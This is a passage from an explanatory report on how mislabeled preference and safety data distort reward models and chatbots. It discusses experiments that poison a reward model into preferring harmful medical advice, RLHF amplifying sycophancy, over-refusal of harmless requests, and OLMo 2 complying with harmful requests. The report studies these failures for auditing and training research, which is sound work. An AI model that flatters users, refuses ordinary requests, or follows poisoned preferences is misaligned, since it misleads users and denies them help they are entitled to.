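Small differences in the table aren't reliable. A second judge rated only 19.2% of the DPO model's responses harmful with no added flips, and the figure fell to 17.4% with 10% of labels flipped before rising to 25.2% with 30% flipped. The original labels may also contain errors, and in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both responses are harmful.

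Wang, Liu and colleagues flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and in a dataset of summaries. To test a reward model, they had a language model write 20 responses and let the reward model pick one. GPT-5 then compared that response with the language model's ordinary output. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained model with the same model before preference training. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

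| Win rate with standard training | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| DPO, conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

In every row, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% did more harm than raising it from zero to 20%. This fits the formula, in which a preference keeps 60% of its distance from a tie when 20% of labels are flipped, but only 20% when 40% are flipped. With 40% flipped, a reward model built on the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B won only 43.9% of comparisons on conversations, so its picks were worse than ordinary output.

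Random flips don't simulate a misread guideline well. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made flips depend on the content by calculating a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length, then flipping the pairs whose probability was high enough. When 10% of the pairs were flipped in HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, a small model trained with DPO still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, but its win rate against the model it started from fell from 87% to 34%.

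A buyer who tested only how well this model ranked responses would have missed most of the damage to its writing. On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, ranking suffered more than writing. With 40% of the labels flipped, ranking accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to guessing, while the win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. Part of the fall in accuracy may be due to training set size, because the run without added flips used a larger set.

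These experiments don't show how much harm a given share of wrong labels does in general. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 10% more flips lowered the win rate by 30%, whereas the first 10% of flips in the Pythia experiment made no clear difference to DPO's win rate. Xu and colleagues also didn't report random flips at the same rates as their content-dependent flips, so their results can't show whether content-dependent flips do more harm than random ones. None of the three experiments reversed the labels of a single harm category and then tested the model on that category.

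### A reward model trained on reversed advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, came closer to testing a concentrated error. They took an open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical advice written by a language model. In each pair, the harmful answer was marked as chosen.

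In one preference pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old with a fever has a first seizure. The chosen answer says there is usually no need to hurry to the emergency department. The rejected answer says a medical professional should see the child that day to rule out something serious, such as meningitis.

The researchers tested the reward model on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written across eight subjects. Before the medical training, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it did so in 87.6% of all pairs and in 86.0% of those outside medicine. The rate was 100% for home safety and 55% for relationships.

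The problem was hard to see on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still slightly above that of an unmodified sister model. Its safety score fell by 11 points to 85.3, a clearer sign of trouble, but it still got most of the safety questions right. The model had apparently learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harmful answers in general. When it compared pairs of answers to broad questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer only 16.9% of the time.

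As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. This copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. The polite answers also tended to be longer and less specific, which may explain some of this effect.

The politeness training and the harmful training both sharply reduced the reward model's ability to separate good advice from bad. Sound answers originally scored 37 points higher on average, but they scored only 3 points higher after the politeness training and 2.6 points lower after the harmful training. The spread of the score gaps shrank less than the average gap, which fell from 2.8 times its standard deviation to 1.3 times in the politeness control. Narrow training can therefore leave a reward model closer to preferring bad advice even when every label is right.

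The reversal took time to appear. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the average gap had fallen to 8 points, but the reward model still preferred the sound answer in 92% of test pairs. Its representations of sound and harmful answers had already moved much closer together. Further training on harmful pairs then turned them slightly, enough for the harmful answers to score higher. The politeness training brought the representations together without reversing their order.

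Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language model on the same pairs with DPO. Its preference for harmful advice, measured by how likely it was to write each answer, rose from 24.8% to 66.8%. But none of its 800 free-form answers to eight broad questions was misaligned by the researchers' test. Training to imitate the harmful answers, without comparing them with the sound ones, produced misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time.

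The DPO result is reassuring about broad misbehavior, but it doesn't show how the model would answer the parent of the child with the seizure, because the free-form test included no questions of that kind.

The labelling errors in this experiment were much more extreme than ordinary vendor errors. All 1,000 labels were wrong and no correct pairs were mixed in, whereas a vendor's wrong labels are usually mixed with many correct ones. The researchers also matched the answers for length and caution, so little besides the harmful advice could explain the labels. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, a batch with 10% random errors would weaken the preference for sound advice but wouldn't reverse it.

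A closer real-world match would be a small specialist batch labeled by one misinformed team and used on its own at the end of training. Even then, probably only some of the labels would be wrong. Most of the results come from single training runs with 1,000 pairs, so they don't show how many wrong labels a reversal takes.

### From the reward model to the language model

A reward model scores responses to prompts that no rater saw, so the errors it learns from bad labels can spread beyond the training pairs. Training the main model to earn high scores can then turn a small error into a large change in behavior.

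Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this step for a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The standard training objective rewards high scores but penalizes moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, it gives each response a new probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_start is the starting model and a smaller β means stronger pressure to earn a high score. A behavior becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to have larger values of exp(r / β) than the rest. Optimization doesn't create the bias in this account. It makes the model use a bias already present in the scores.

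The same mathematics applies to unnecessary refusals. Suppose wrong labels make a reward model score every refusal 1.05 points above every helpful answer, the size of the reversed gap in the earlier example. The table shows how often the trained model would then refuse harmless household questions.

| Refusals before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 30% | 78% |
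| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 6.3% |

The reward model's error is the same throughout the table, but its effect grows with optimization pressure. Users might not notice it when the pressure is weak, but when it is strong, a model that used to refuse one question in 20 refuses most questions.

Companies can also use a reward model without changing the language model, by generating several responses and showing the user the one with the highest score. If 5% of responses are refusals and refusals always score highest, a user shown the top-scoring of 20 responses will see a refusal about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

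This danger may not show up in average scores, because when training optimizes strongly for reward, a few responses with very high scores can matter more than all the others. A reward model might score dangerous answers lower on average but give an extremely high score to a rare kind that sounds especially authoritative, and training would favor that kind. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval likewise made wrong answers more convincing.

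In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favoring agreement were common and changed behavior in every setup they considered. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model against their reversed reward model. They cite research in which language models learned misaligned behavior from a reward signal, so a language model trained against their reward model would plausibly learn its error, but nobody has shown this.

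Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so it doesn't search for new responses that a separate reward model overrates. This removes one way that labelling errors can be amplified, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which optimizing too hard caused similar problems in DPO and related methods.

### What limits the damage

The most direct remedy is correct data on the same subject. In the self-harm example, 400 of the 500 labels are wrong. Adding 300 correct pairs on self-harm would only bring the model to no preference either way, because half of the 800 labels would still be wrong. Adding 1,500 would lower the error rate to 20% and restore a preference of 0.74. Relabeling the original 500 pairs would work better and take a third as many labels. Correct pairs on other subjects help only if the model applies what it learns from them to self-harm.

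Starting with a model that almost never shows the bad behavior also gives some protection against labelling errors, as the second row of the refusal table shows. Earlier training on good written answers can produce such a model. The protection is weaker on new or rare requests, where the model's behavior is less predictable, and companies often buy more data to cover these requests.

Later training can correct an error or make it worse. Training on accurate examples of self-harm conversations should help, while training only on coding may leave the error unchanged. The politeness control gives reason to doubt that harmless training is neutral, although it tested a reward model rather than a finished chatbot.

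Rule-based graders reduce the model's dependence on raters' choices. A grader that checks whether a response includes a suitable crisis line isn't affected by a rater's dislike of long answers. In OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, this approach outperformed training on human safety data. But a badly written rule also causes systematic error.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting a known bias by subtracting just enough reward from the unwanted behavior that training can't make it more common than it was in the starting model. This requires a way to recognize the behavior automatically, and it can't help with an error the company hasn't discovered.

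Output filters act after the model has written a response. If wrong labels raise the share of harmful responses from 1% to 5% and a filter blocks 90% of them, the share that reaches users rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The filter is less useful if the company trained it on labels from the same raters, because it may miss the same harms. Filters also can't fix over-refusal, since blocking responses doesn't produce the helpful answer the model failed to write.

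It is uncertain how well these safeguards work together. The label-flip experiments tested models after a short series of training steps, whereas a commercial model goes through many stages and often has filters around it. The same number of wrong labels may do less harm in a commercial product than in an experiment, but stronger optimization could increase the harm.

### Losses designed for wrong labels

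Several methods are designed to reduce the harm without identifying which labels are wrong. cDPO treats every label as only probably right, so it stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once the model is fairly confident. rDPO is meant to cancel the average effect of randomly flipped labels. The unbiased version of DPO by Wang, Liu and colleagues largely ignores pairs where the label strongly conflicts with the model's own ranking.

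The table shows how hard each method pushes the model toward the recorded label, calculated from the published formulas for an assumed flip rate of 20%. A negative number means the method pushes the model away from that label.

| Method | Model strongly disagrees with the label (gap −3) | Model is undecided (gap 0) | Model strongly agrees (gap 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
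| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO partly reverses the labels of the pairs in each small group that most strongly contradict what the model has learned. It also limits the influence of pairs with very large losses.

These methods often help when the flips are random. With 40% of labels flipped, the unbiased version of DPO won 85.6% of comparisons on conversations, while ordinary DPO won 69.8%. But results vary between experiments. On summaries with the same flip rate, Dr.DPO did better than the unbiased method. In the Pythia experiment, cDPO produced more harmful responses than ordinary DPO at every flip rate. Researchers also tend to report the tests in which their own method does well.

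Some of the improvement may have little to do with wrong labels. Dr.DPO and CompassDPO greatly reduced harmful responses on Pythia even when no label flips were added. They may have corrected errors already in the dataset, or they may have trained the model more effectively. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that CompassDPO isn't designed to prevent over-refusal, so a company would need to check that a lower harm rate doesn't come from refusing too much.

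Most of these methods depend on assumptions that safety data can easily break. rDPO needs the flip rate as an input, and buyers rarely know it. The unbiased method tolerates an estimate that is too high and allows different flip rates for different pairs. But every rate has to be below 50%, so the method doesn't cover a self-harm category with 80% of its labels flipped.

The unbiased method also assumes that each pair has one right answer, so it treats all disagreement as error. If 30% of raters honestly prefer the other response and the company sets the assumed flip rate to 30%, the method trains the model toward complete confidence in the majority's view. Ordinary training would keep the model's preference near 70%.

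The method by Xu and colleagues can handle flip rates above 50% because it estimates a separate rate for each pair and can reverse the direction in which that pair trains the model. With 40% content-dependent flips in HH_Golden, its model ranked 98.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO. But the researchers generated the flips from the same kinds of features that the method uses to predict them, such as response length. Labelling errors caused by a misunderstanding about fiction or self-harm may not be related to length.

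CompassDPO has a similar weakness because it relies on the preference the model forms early in training. If most self-harm labels are wrong, the model will probably learn the wrong preference first. The method would then treat some of the correct labels as errors and reduce their influence.

No loss function can solve this problem from the labels alone, because a category in which 80% of labels wrongly favor refusals looks the same as one in which the company's policy calls for refusals. Only people who know the policy can tell the two apart, so the company still needs the expert relabeling described in the previous section.

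## Which failures of real models have been traced to preference and safety data?

Researchers have traced one harmful behavior of a released model to specific preference pairs, but a language model, not paid raters, had picked the preferred responses in those pairs. For human-rated data, the best evidence comes from small research models trained on a dataset from 2022. Both cases rely on public data, because outsiders can't run the necessary tests on data that a company bought privately.

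To trace a failure to preference or safety data, researchers need the data, a model trained on it that shows the failure, and a second model trained the same way on a changed version of the data. If the failure shrinks when they remove the suspect pairs, those pairs probably helped cause it. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the model learned the behavior in pretraining or at another stage.

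| Failure | Is the data public? | Does a model trained on it fail? | Did anyone publish a comparison with changed data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 helps with some harmful requests | Yes | Yes, a released model | Yes |
| Models trained on HH-RLHF refuse harmless questions about some groups | Yes | Yes, small research models | Yes, but the change was broad |
| Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF refuse harmless requests | Yes | Yes, research models | No, only with a changed training method |
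| Chatbots agree with users' mistaken beliefs | Partly | Yes, released models | No |
| GPT-4o flattered users in April 2025 | No | Yes, a released model | No |

### Harmful pairs in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that the model sometimes helps with a harmful request if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, 7.6% of its responses were harmful. The version from just before DPO training almost never complied, with or without the formatting instruction.

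The DPO data contained 378,341 pairs. To make them, the developers collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o score them against a rubric. The top-scoring response became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took harmful responses from the DPO model and harmless ones from the earlier version. They fed both sets through the earlier version and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction that represented the change in behavior. They then calculated the same difference between the chosen and rejected responses in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In many pairs near the top, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected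 one refused.

They then changed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point. The table shows the share of harmful responses afterwards.

| Pairs changed | Deleted | Chosen and rejected swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Swapping the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 78%, which is the paper's headline result. But swapping random pairs reduced it by 35%, so part of the drop did not depend on which pairs were swapped. Deletion gives a cleaner comparison because deleting random pairs made little difference.

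Deleting far fewer pairs also worked. A language model ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and deleting the top 3,000, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.5%. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which a small share of wrong labels does a lot of damage if the errors are concentrated.

OLMo 2 is the only case in the table with a released model and a targeted comparison. It shows that mislabeled pairs can remain in the data through an ordinary production process and make the resulting model less safe. Human raters who reward a response for following every instruction might create similar pairs, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

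### The audit of Anthropic's dataset

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains human judgments. For one part of the dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and then compared pairs of responses. Another, larger part covers helpfulness. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset and trained models on it.

The auditors read about 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

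These shares depend on the auditors' judgment. One person labeled each response, and a second round of labels on 400 of them gave a kappa of 0.50, although the totals barely changed. Kumar and colleagues' automated judge rated only about 7% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF's single-turn pairs unsafe, but that sample included the helpfulness part, and the judge may have applied a narrower definition of harm.

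Chehbouni and colleagues used three older models that had little or no safety training. They trained three versions of each: one on the helpfulness part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset minus every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The versions trained on the helpfulness part alone refused at most 1.4% of prompts, harmless or harmful. The table gives the refusal rates for the other two versions.

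| Model | Harmless prompts, full data | Harmless prompts, terms removed | Harmful prompts, full data | Harmful prompts, terms removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

The researchers also took 25 harmless prompts about demographic groups from XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, and substituted each of the 50 terms for the group in every prompt. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

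They attribute the gap to where the terms appear in the data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part, where crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" are more common in ordinary requests for help. A model can therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger. Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of harmless prompts for nearly every group, which supports this explanation.

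The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Removing about 4% of the pairs also made the models refuse fewer harmful prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker tendency to refuse in general. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also counts replies where a model says it doesn't understand, and those may have a different cause.

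If most prompts that mention a group are hostile, the model may learn the wrong association even when a rater labels every pair correctly. An acceptance test that checks labels one at a time would miss this failure, so a buyer would also have to compare how often each group appears in hostile and ordinary prompts.

HH-RLHF is four years old and differs from later commercial data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons from people who followed its guidelines, with longer conversations than in the public datasets. But researchers still use HH-RLHF. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models on 2,312 of its pairs, and the 2026 search by Song and colleagues found thousands of apparent labeling errors in it.

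### Two explanations for over-refusal

Over-refusal may occur because raters reward any response that avoids harm, even a useless one. The audit supports this. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports that models trained on HH-RLHF avoided role-play, asked follow-up questions and were more cautious about medical advice. In OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, human safety data also made a chatbot refuse many harmless requests.

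Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, blame the training objective instead. They argue that DPO keeps pushing on pairs the model already gets right. Their alternative, called Suan, uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x) + τ) + β × drift

The first term compares how likely the model is to write the chosen and rejected responses, and τ is a constant set to 1. Drift is a penalty that grows as the probability of either response moves away from its value in the frozen copy.

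Suppose the frozen copy assigns equal probability to a refusal and a harmful answer, and training has made the refusal 20 times as likely as the answer. Compared with the start of training, DPO with β = 0.1 still pushes toward the refusal about 85% as hard, while the first term of Suan's loss pushes only 7% as hard. DPO may therefore keep strengthening refusals long after the model has learned to prefer them, and the model can start refusing harmless requests too.

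Cherednichenko and Klypa gave eight models basic instruction-following training, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with different objectives. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses in a pair. SafeDPO drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and swaps the chosen and rejected responses when only the chosen one is unsafe. The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and HarmBench contains harmful requests.

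| Training | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench | Harmful responses on HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 4% | 2% | 40% |
| DPO | 25% | 32% | 5% |
| SafeDPO | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| IPO | 7% | 4% | 26% |
| Suan | 7% | 4% | 12% |

DPO, IPO and Suan learned from the same labels, yet DPO's refusal rate on OR-Bench was eight times that of the other two, so the training objective clearly matters. But Suan gave more than twice as many harmful responses as DPO, so some of its advantage over DPO comes from refusing less overall. The researchers had also tuned Suan partly on XSTest, while the other methods used default settings.

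Another reason the results need independent confirmation is that some of the paper's helpfulness scores fit a pattern that separate training runs would almost never produce. The scores are lower after training on HH-RLHF than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. For all eight models, to the two decimals published, the HH-RLHF score equals the PKU-SafeRLHF score multiplied by 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. The comparison therefore isn't usable as evidence about HH-RLHF.

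DPO does not always cause over-refusal. OLMo 2 refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts before DPO and 6.8% afterwards. Its preference data covered a wide range of ordinary requests, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF consists of safety data. The mix of prompts may therefore matter more than the training objective or the accuracy of individual labels.

The two explanations are compatible. The data probably determines whether training favors refusals, and the objective determines how far the model goes in that direction. Neither team tested the label explanation directly. Chehbouni and colleagues removed pairs without correcting any labels, and Cherednichenko and Klypa changed only the training method.

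### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe the features of each response, then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors.

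Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a mistake. The researchers also found some sycophancy in a model before it was trained with a reward model, so preference data can't be the only cause. They didn't retrain a model on data without this preference. The more recent analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows how training can amplify a reward model's small bias toward agreement, but it doesn't trace sycophancy in any released chatbot to a faulty batch of data.

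The best-known failure of this kind involved feedback from ChatGPT users rather than purchased data. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also named other changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of the user, and thought the combination might have caused the problem.

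If paid raters' judgments went into that main reward, they may have helped prevent sycophancy until the update. OpenAI didn't publish the data or a comparison that isolated the effect of the users' ratings. Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

### Why private data is hard to blame

Xiao and Aranguri found that some of the 20 language models behind OLMo 2's data had written an unusually large share of the suspect chosen responses. Removing all data from the four most over-represented models cut harmful responses from 7.6% to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they ranked the pairs. A company could do the same with the raters or vendors behind the data it buys if it recorded who supplied each label.

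Public datasets often lack that information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that HelpSteer2 originally included only the average of five people's scores, and that a later update added the individual scores. It also warns that a narrow or poorly documented choice of annotators can amplify bias in the models trained on their labels.

Even with complete records, removing one source at a time can mislead. Suppose two vendors each supply 300 pairs that wrongly favor refusing questions about household chemicals, and the company has 200 correct pairs on the subject. Removing either vendor's data leaves 300 wrong pairs and 200 correct ones, so the model would probably still refuse. Neither vendor's data would seem responsible, although the two sets together caused the failure.

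Outsiders have far less evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't say which vendors supplied their human data. A company that says nothing about its vendors after an incident may have found their data sound, corrected bad batches before training, or never tested the data. If a company did blame a vendor, that wouldn't prove the vendor was at fault, because the company usually wrote the guideline and accepted the delivery, so it has an interest in blaming someone else.
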